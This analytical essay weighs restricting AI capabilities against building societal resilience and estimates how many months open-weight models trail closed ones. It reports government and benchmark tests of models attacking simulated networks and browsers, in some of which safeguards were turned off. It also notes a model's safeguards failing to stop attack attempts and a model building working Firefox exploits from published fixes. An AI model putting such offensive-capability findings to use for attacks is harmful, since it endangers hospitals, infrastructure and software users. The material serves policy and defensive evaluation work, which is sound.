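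An engineered pandemic is the example that fits best, but it differs from the easy bomb because the attacker still has to obtain or make the pathogen. Bostrom himself proposes that a few closely monitored companies supply DNA as a service, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. This is partial monitoring of a bottleneck, and it remains useful as long as the bottleneck exists. If the bottleneck disappeared, the case for near-complete monitoring would depend on there being no other defence. Outbreak monitoring and better air filters, which Bostrom also recommends, would weaken that case if they could contain a release before it killed very many people.

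## The case for preparing society instead

Air filters and outbreak monitoring protect people regardless of who releases a pathogen or which model helped to design it. Some writers would put most of the effort into defences like these, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. Some of them accept that each new capability starts in few hands, and want society to use the time before it spreads to prepare. Others think that restricting AI weakens defence, and would rather make capable models widely available to defenders.

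### Using the delay

In April 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for using the delay to prepare society. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to Hendrycks and his co-authors. She accepts most of their premises: AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, and society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

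Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls. She writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A rule aimed at the frontier, such as a duty to report the largest training runs, therefore applies only to a few rich companies. But a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people each year, so keeping terrorists away from that capability gets harder with time.

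To show where enforcement would lead, she imagines that engineers kept finding ways to build a nuclear weapon from less uranium at lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles and plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. In AI, anyone with a few good graphics chips would be in the landowner's position, and watching all of them would come close to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

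Many opponents of restriction stop there, but Toner points out that the attacks would still be possible. She proposes to use the preparation window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences against what attackers will soon be able to do. In her account the window opens when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it, and closes when the capability is widely available:

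preparation window = warning before the capability appears + lag.

The hospitals in the earlier example were exposed for 12 months. A clear forecast nine months before the capability appeared would cut that to three months if the hospitals started work when they received it. Toner judged in April 2025 that the window had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

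She suggests preparing for hacking by training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, building the best models' skills into ordinary security software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For engineered pathogens, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work on many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She describes these as sketches by a non-expert. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and local governments or single companies could start on some without an international agreement.

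Toner is closer to some supporters of restriction than the title of her essay suggests. She favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and sees promise in chip export controls that limit who can build the largest clusters. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want little more than to hold back open releases for a year or two. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

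### Where defences can go

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more systematic account of the possible defences. They divide the path from an AI system to its worst effects into five steps:

1. **Development.** Someone builds a system with the capability.
2. **Diffusion.** The system becomes available to various users.
3. **Use.** Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm.
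4. **Initial harm.** The use leads to a first harmful event.
5. **Impact.** Further damage follows from that event.

Rules about who may train or download a model affect which models are developed and how widely they spread. Adaptation means taking both as given and trying to reduce the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to climate policy, where governments can cut carbon emissions or adjust to a warmer climate, and usually need to do both.

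The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone with a message written for that person. The criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages automatically and sends them to an arms manufacturer's staff. An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files, which is the initial harm. He sells them to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result. The company and the government can intervene before each of these events.

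| Type of measure | Purpose | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer attempts | The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find |
| Defence | Fewer successful attempts | It trains staff, installs software that warns of suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | Less damage from each success | It plants misleading documents among the real ones, and the government gives engineers with unwritten know-how less reason to work for the foreign state |

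The effects of these measures multiply. In simplified form,

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

If each of the three types of measure halved its own factor, the expected damage would fall to an eighth. An attacker can undo some of this reduction, for instance by having the model write ten times as many messages. Remedies achieve little when one successful attack would kill millions of people within weeks, so in such cases nearly all of the reduction would have to come from avoidance and defence.

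Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it can do this well. They don't expect adaptation to be quick. Measures to reduce smoking, for example, took decades even after most people understood the harm. They therefore present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and recommend staged access to give society more time to adapt.

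### Why restriction might weaken defence

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose extraordinary government powers over AI, disagree with restriction more deeply than Toner does. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that most attempts to keep AI in few hands would make society less safe in the long run.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a phishing campaign consists of tasks that are harmless by themselves, such as reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email. Only the attacker's own code connects these tasks, so the model lacks the information to distinguish a criminal from a marketing department. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access work without that information. Engineers developed these defences against human attackers over decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen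 them instead of relying on the model to refuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it leaves little to fall back on if someone steals the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model. A government that spent years guarding models might neglect hospital software and DNA screening, leaving them unprepared for an attack. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare nonproliferation to a dam that eventually breaks.

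Concentration also creates its own dangers. If most applications rely on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research requires. Defenders elsewhere might have to work with weaker tools while a determined attacker trained his own model. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the power that a few AI companies would gain over everyone else. They think that if AI develops like earlier technologies, such social and political harms will matter far more than the catastrophes that restriction aims to prevent.

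The brittleness argument is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but a weaker reason to avoid it, because a government can guard weights and pay for better hospital software at the same time. The case for avoiding restriction is stronger if the two compete for money and attention, and some evidence suggests they do. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the US government responded to the new hacking models by prioritizing restrictions over help for critical infrastructure.

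Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, because they think precaution and liability suit AI less well. Precaution requires someone to identify the danger before release, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses. Liability applies after the harm, when its cause may be unclear. Resilience means acting in advance so that an attack does less damage, whatever form it takes.

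Many of their proposals would be useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence. Their support for open-weight releases and more competition between AI companies is more controversial. They concede that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

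Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download a fuzzer, but defenders benefited more, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems, and software became safer. They admit that earlier changes in hacking were painful, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

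Fuzzers are an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI, because a skilled person still has to turn the flaws they find into attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, is highly capable of building complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but say that defenders can benefit from the model too.

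### When defence is slower than the window

A software flaw stops being dangerous only after someone finds it, the maker writes and delivers a fix, and the user installs it. AI has made the search much faster. Fasano and colleagues write that vetted defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The later steps are slower. War on the Rocks reported in April 2026 that developers had patched fewer than one percent of the flaws Mythos had found. Anthropic had announced the model only that month, so the figure shows the size of the backlog at the time, not how much of it developers eventually cleared.

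Users add further delay. Security teams would ideally apply the most critical updates within hours, but organisations sometimes take months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* cites Anthropic's view that the work may take years for critical infrastructure as a whole.

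Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, using fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of compute, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read people's files just by getting them to load a web page. The model compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. Finding more flaws doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse unless companies also deliver updates faster.

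The value of a short window depends on whether a defence is useful before it is finished. If hospitals repair their systems at a steady rate over 18 months, a third of them are safe after six months, and with nine more months' warning, five in six would be. A vaccine, by contrast, protects nobody until it is ready. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19, one of the fastest ever developed, took nearly 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation in Britain. With an engineered virus, scientists may not know what to make a vaccine against until after the attack, which is why Toner emphasises broad-spectrum drugs and factories that can switch production quickly. Stockpiles of masks help even when incomplete, but a government has to fund and order them before anyone needs them.

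The first third of hospitals to finish are also likely to be the richest. BISI expects Anthropic's restricted release to give well-resourced defenders a temporary advantage. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that firms may lack the money and staff to use a defensive advantage that exists in theory. Kapoor and Narayanan share this concern and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

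Because defences are slow to build, Toner proposes starting earlier and slightly delaying the spread of the capability. Kapoor and Narayanan think that slow defences strengthen their case, since preparation is more urgent if a restriction delays the spread by only a few months. They blame the lack of progress partly on politics, because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. This helps to explain the slow progress, but gives little reason to expect the work to go faster.

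The autumn of 2026 provided an early test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open-weight model from the start. Soon after he made that claim, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to talk about "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view, because the trouble has mostly affected firms that run large digital products and because a flaw is only one part of a working attack. But he says he is nervous, and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for such an expensive and turbulent change. So far the evidence fits his expectation that people will muddle through, although attackers had only had GLM-5.3 for two or three months when he wrote.

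### Harms without an adequate defence

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may come too late when damage is permanent. A company can restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths in a pandemic cannot be reversed.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments can act now on the physical steps that a biological attack still requires, such as by tracking dangerous materials or asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report the gaps they find. In their 2025 essay, they also argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because existing defences work equally well against attackers who use AI. That is true of DNA screening, but it doesn't make existing defences sufficient. If AI let ten times as many people place a dangerous order, a screen that missed one order in a hundred would let through ten times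 as many dangerous orders. DNA screening is also a form of partial monitoring, so in biology the case for resilience depends partly on the same bottleneck that supporters of restriction want to watch.

Toner doesn't claim that her strategy will always work. She fears that several new threats could arrive together, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects progress on that scale. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, and that the resulting models will overturn most assumptions about what AI cannot do. A society that needed 18 months for each defence would then face new threats long before it had dealt with the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow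 gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

Because of these limits, other writers want resilience alongside controls on AI. *Beyond the Binary* calls the present a "narrow window" for preparation, which it says should reinforce governance, not replace it. Tse and colleagues would consider resilience when deciding whether to release a model's weights, since the same model may be an acceptable risk for a well-prepared society but not for an unprepared one. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because people in every country, including the least prepared, can download the weights once they are released.

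### The length of the window and the speed of defence

Toner's strategy works only if defenders can finish the most important defences before advanced AI capabilities spread widely. In 2025, she described this lag as months or years. For hacking skills, AISI now puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Without earlier warning, that is enough time to fix a browser, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment. According to Aspen Digital, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told company boards in June 2026 to act within months, not years.

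Less is known about how fast defences can improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. For cyberattacks, the most useful figure would be the share of hospitals, power companies and similar organisations that have installed fixes for software flaws by the time an open-weight model can exploit them. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute, because it can rise quickly while the share of protected organisations barely changes.

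Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends less on how long the most capable AI stays in few hands, because they would build defences in any case and give defenders access to the same models as attackers. Their approach only works if defenders gain at least as much from those models as attackers do. That is plausible for a software company that can test and update its own products within days. But a hospital whose machines can't be updated would gain much less from a list of the machines' flaws than an attacker would.

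## How many months the lead lasts

The hospitals in the earlier example needed 18 months for their repairs, so they would be exposed for 15 months if the lag were three months and for 11 if it were seven. Published estimates of the lag range from roughly three to seven months, partly because researchers test different skills and partly because researchers count the months differently.

### How researchers count a lag

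Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by giving it a set of test tasks, finding the first closed model that did at least as well on them, and counting the time between the two release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for the main open-weight releases since May 2024. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at its level.

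Raschka took his scores from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models from different years on one scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. He puts the flagship releases at roughly two to six months behind.

An open-weight model falls further behind closed models after its release, because its score stays the same while time passes. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag both at release and on 3 December. At release the lag was 64 days, which is how long Anthropic's customers had that level of ability before anyone could download it. By 3 December the model was still the best open-weight one, but closed models had been at its level for 93 days.

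The two can be far apart. Suppose a new open-weight leader appeared every 100 days and was always 90 days behind at release. The lag today would climb from 90 days to 190 before each new release, and would average 140. More generally,

average lag today = lag at release + half the time between releases.

Two researchers studying the same models could therefore report different lags, one of three months and the other of four and a half. The lag at release is closer to what defenders need to know, because it measures how long a capability stayed behind a developer's controls.

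Even the lag at release can make an open-weight model look closer than it is, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 until a company releases one that scores 350. Three months later, an open-weight model scores 310. The first closed model to reach 310 was the one that scored 350, so the open-weight model counts as three months behind, although it scores 40 points lower. An open-weight model that matches the 350-point model may take much longer to appear, and until one does, researchers can give only a minimum for that lag.

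### General ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the most capable models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in ECI score was about 7 points.

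The gap has varied widely around that average. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4. But in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka, using a different index, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well within the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had changed its method. In 2025 it averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each level of ability. In 2026 it calculated, for each day, how long ago any model had first reached the level of the best open-weight model, then averaged over days. The second method includes the waiting time between releases.

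The result also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 153.5. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than that difference, so Kimi K2.6 may be just as good. To allow for this, Epoch recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

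Six months seems the better estimate of how long it takes for an equally good model to become available, since a model that wins only one comparison in 20 is probably a little worse. The difference in points suggests that even six months may be too low. Epoch compares 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Some analysts see the lag shrinking over a longer period. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that the lag on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly 10 months around December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single trend line is misleading because each test suits the models of its time. They divide the history into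 three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and test each era's models on the tasks that mattered then. A leading company jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others work out what it did and catch up. By their measure, open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

Three eras allow only two such comparisons, which is little evidence for a trend. Cloutier and colleagues also measure how long it takes to match the first closed model of an era, and the leading company may have released a better one by then. But they describe a gap that opens and closes in cycles, which fits Epoch's data well. If they are right, an average lag is a poor guide to the period after a breakthrough, when defenders most need the time.

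The lag is also longer for people with ordinary computers, because the leading open-weight models are too large to run on them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research, as of August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Hacking skills

Averages across many subjects say little about any one dangerous skill. Hacking is the only one for which several organisations have published a lag.

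AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular cybersecurity skill. Eighteen are suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

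The other test uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps without human help. AISI estimates that the chain would take an expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

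In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes the larger gap on the network as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. That is plausible, since a long attack requires a model to combine skills and recover from mistakes. AISI is more cautious because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long attack.

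AISI states several other limits. Its staff made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so AISI probably underestimates their abilities slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders or security software. The results apply only to hacking and don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

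The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. The model's overall ability was further behind, level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

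By contrast, Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but did much worse than the best closed models in a joint hacking test by the British and American institutes. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that gives models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far they get in exploiting them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 76.2 percent for the leading US models, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models 28.5.

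The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models use a wider range of tasks. Even so, the gap between Kimi K3's hacking and general scores is large enough to matter. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on the answers of a closed model whose filters blocked advanced hacking requests, which would have taught it less about hacking than about other subjects.

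The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, from October 2026, is about six or seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best closed models had already reached similar scores, with GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

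AISI's July estimate and Epoch's later, longer one are consistent with a lag that hardly changed. AISI counted from the release of each open-weight model, whereas Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was in use by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. If its weights were public by then, its lag at release was at least eight weeks shorter than Epoch's estimate, or no more than about five months.

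Epoch's scores also partly resolve the question AISI left open in July. About six months after Mythos Preview appeared, no open-weight model had matched its score of 165, while the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171.

| Measure | Published | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months; 7 points |
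| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule; 8 points |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release; 177 days on 3 December |
| CAISI, overall ability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
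| AISI, 70 narrow hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI / CAISI, hacking | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not given in months; 32% against 76% on ExploitBench |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, counted back from October |

### Why the figures differ

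Estimates of how far behind a single model is can vary as much as estimates for different models. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would make it at most two months behind. On yaroslavvb's chart, it is 3.4 months behind. CAISI's overall estimate is six months, and the lag on AISI's simulated network is almost seven.

Part of the explanation is that developers can train for public tests. If the questions are on the internet, they may have been in a model's training data, or the developer may have trained the model on similar ones until its score rose. CAISI found signs of this with GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78.

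The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* compared a group of private tests with a separate group of public ones. Both showed a similar trend over time, but the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that ratio applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Epoch agrees that its index probably understates the gap for this reason.

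In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 on the company's index, 6 points behind GPT-5.5. When the company moved the index towards private tests in October, the gap between the leading closed and open-weight models reportedly widened from 3 points to 12. The wider gap does not show that the lag quadrupled, because points on the two versions are not the same size and the company changed the tasks as well as their secrecy. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version includes long office projects with thousands of source files, and 657 business tasks that outsiders cannot see. Two public tests still make up 15 percent of the score.

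Harder tasks can widen the gap even when the questions are public. GLM-5.2 and the closed models all scored above 95 percent on one of CAISI's high-school mathematics tests, so that test could hardly distinguish them. ExploitBench is also public, but GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on it in CAISI's own run and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Private questions therefore only partly explain why newer tests show a larger gap.

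Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that its developer may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. Selected defenders had Anthropic's Mythos from April 2026, so a count that starts with the public version in June misses two months for any skill Mythos already had in April. Those two months matter less for judging how much time defenders had, because most defenders couldn't use the model before June either.

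Other problems exaggerate the lag. A model's score depends partly on the instructions, software tools and time the tester gives it. Companies that sell closed models handle much of this setup for their customers, but people who download a model's weights have to do it themselves. A tester who puts in little effort will get less out of an open-weight model than a determined attacker would. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower until its staff used the instructions Z.AI recommends.

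Testers who want to keep their questions private may also send them to another company that hosts the same weights, rather than to a Chinese developer. The LessWrong analysis warns that some of these hosts run the models badly, so private tests may overstate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published results. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to explain the wide gap it measured on PortBench.

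The length of the lead also depends on when an open-weight model counts as open. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them. Raschka's lag of 95 days runs to the publication of the weights. The lag to the launch of the service would be about 84 days if Moonshot kept to its plan. The later date is the right one for assessing misuse, because Moonshot could still monitor and block users until it published the weights.

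The general lag at release is probably nearer six months than three, because most of the problems that understate it affect every public index, while a careful tester can largely avoid the poor set-up and hosting that overstate it. The evidence on hacking is better, because two governments tested the same model in different ways and both found a lag of about four months on most tasks. The lag seems to be a few months longer for long attacks.

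### Whether the missing part is the dangerous part

We can't tell just from knowing that a model is six months behind whether it lacks only some polish or the one skill that makes an attack possible.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 seemed unable to complete the hardest attacks. On ExploitBench, the best closed models reached the highest level, full control of the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that on its hardest set of tasks, the model did relevant research into software flaws but never completed an attack that the testers could verify. Partial progress toward controlling a computer doesn't give an attacker control of it, so a model with a third of the points may pose much less than a third of the danger.

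The network test points the other way. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. That is a large difference in reliability, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each run has a 10 percent chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65 percent after ten runs and 90 percent after 22. A model that succeeds seven times in ten passes 90 percent after two. In effect, the attacker with the weaker model needs 20 more runs. He may well be able to afford them, since AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. In a real network, however, each failed run could alert the defenders, and ten runs are too few to be sure that the true rate is 10 percent.

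Open-weight models may also gain the missing skill quickly. Within about three months of the Kimi K3 test, researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build the working attacks on Firefox described earlier, so an open-weight model could by then complete some attacks. GLM-5.3 still might not have reached the highest level on ExploitBench, which covers part of Chrome rather than Firefox.

The published lags are based on what models can do, which is not always what a criminal can get them to do. Both institutes turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test. For some requests, an open-weight model that is months behind may be more useful to a criminal than a more capable closed model that refuses.

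For biological weapons, the published tests do not yet show whether the lead lasts three months or three years. AISI says its results cannot be extended to other fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, in more detail, than the US models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Science questions with known answers are a poor substitute, because they don't test whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work.

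## Whether falling training costs erode the lead

Open-weight models tend to match closed ones within about six months, although many of their developers spend much less on compute than the leaders. Falling training costs may be one reason, but the declines researchers have measured are too slow to explain such a short lag on their own. The largest companies also benefit from cheaper training.

### Why cheaper training helps both sides

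A simple model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, shows how this works. A developer spends money on training. The price of chips determines how much compute the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that compute performs. If H stands for hardware and A for algorithms, then

performance = A(compute) = A(H(money)).

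Both H and A improve over time. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to recognise images with a given accuracy. Together, these trends would make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year, or 160 times cheaper over four years. Actual costs fell by a similar amount. Training a program to label pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

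As compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect), which helps the developer with the largest budget too.

Suppose that three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on each model, and that training gets three times cheaper every year. Today, only the first can afford to train a model with some dangerous skill. The second can afford to after 25 months and the third after 50. But after 25 months, the first developer's $100 million buys training that would cost $1 billion today. That developer still has the best model, which may have a more dangerous skill that nobody else can reproduce yet.

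Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders will use their better models for defence, for instance to detect and stop attacks by weaker ones. They doubt this would work everywhere. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker one.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer gets the same improvements at the same time, and that each developer uses only the models it trains. None of these assumptions is quite true. The largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, and both lengthen the lead. If a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use that model without waiting for training costs to fall.

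Cheaper training may also encourage the leaders to spend more. Epoch AI argued this after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, which led many commentators to expect that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI reasoned that DeepSeek's main innovations should also improve much larger models and so make large training runs more worthwhile. Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly.

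### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually express progress in algorithms and training data as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Published estimates for language models range from about 3 to 60.

The lowest estimate of yearly algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of ability and gives about 6× per year. The highest estimate, 16× or 60× per year depending on how one averages the data, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Ho has since reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch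 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI, measured | 16- to 60-fold | | Pre-training and post-training, 2023 to 2025 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Recent years and the next one |
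| Epoch AI's review, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |

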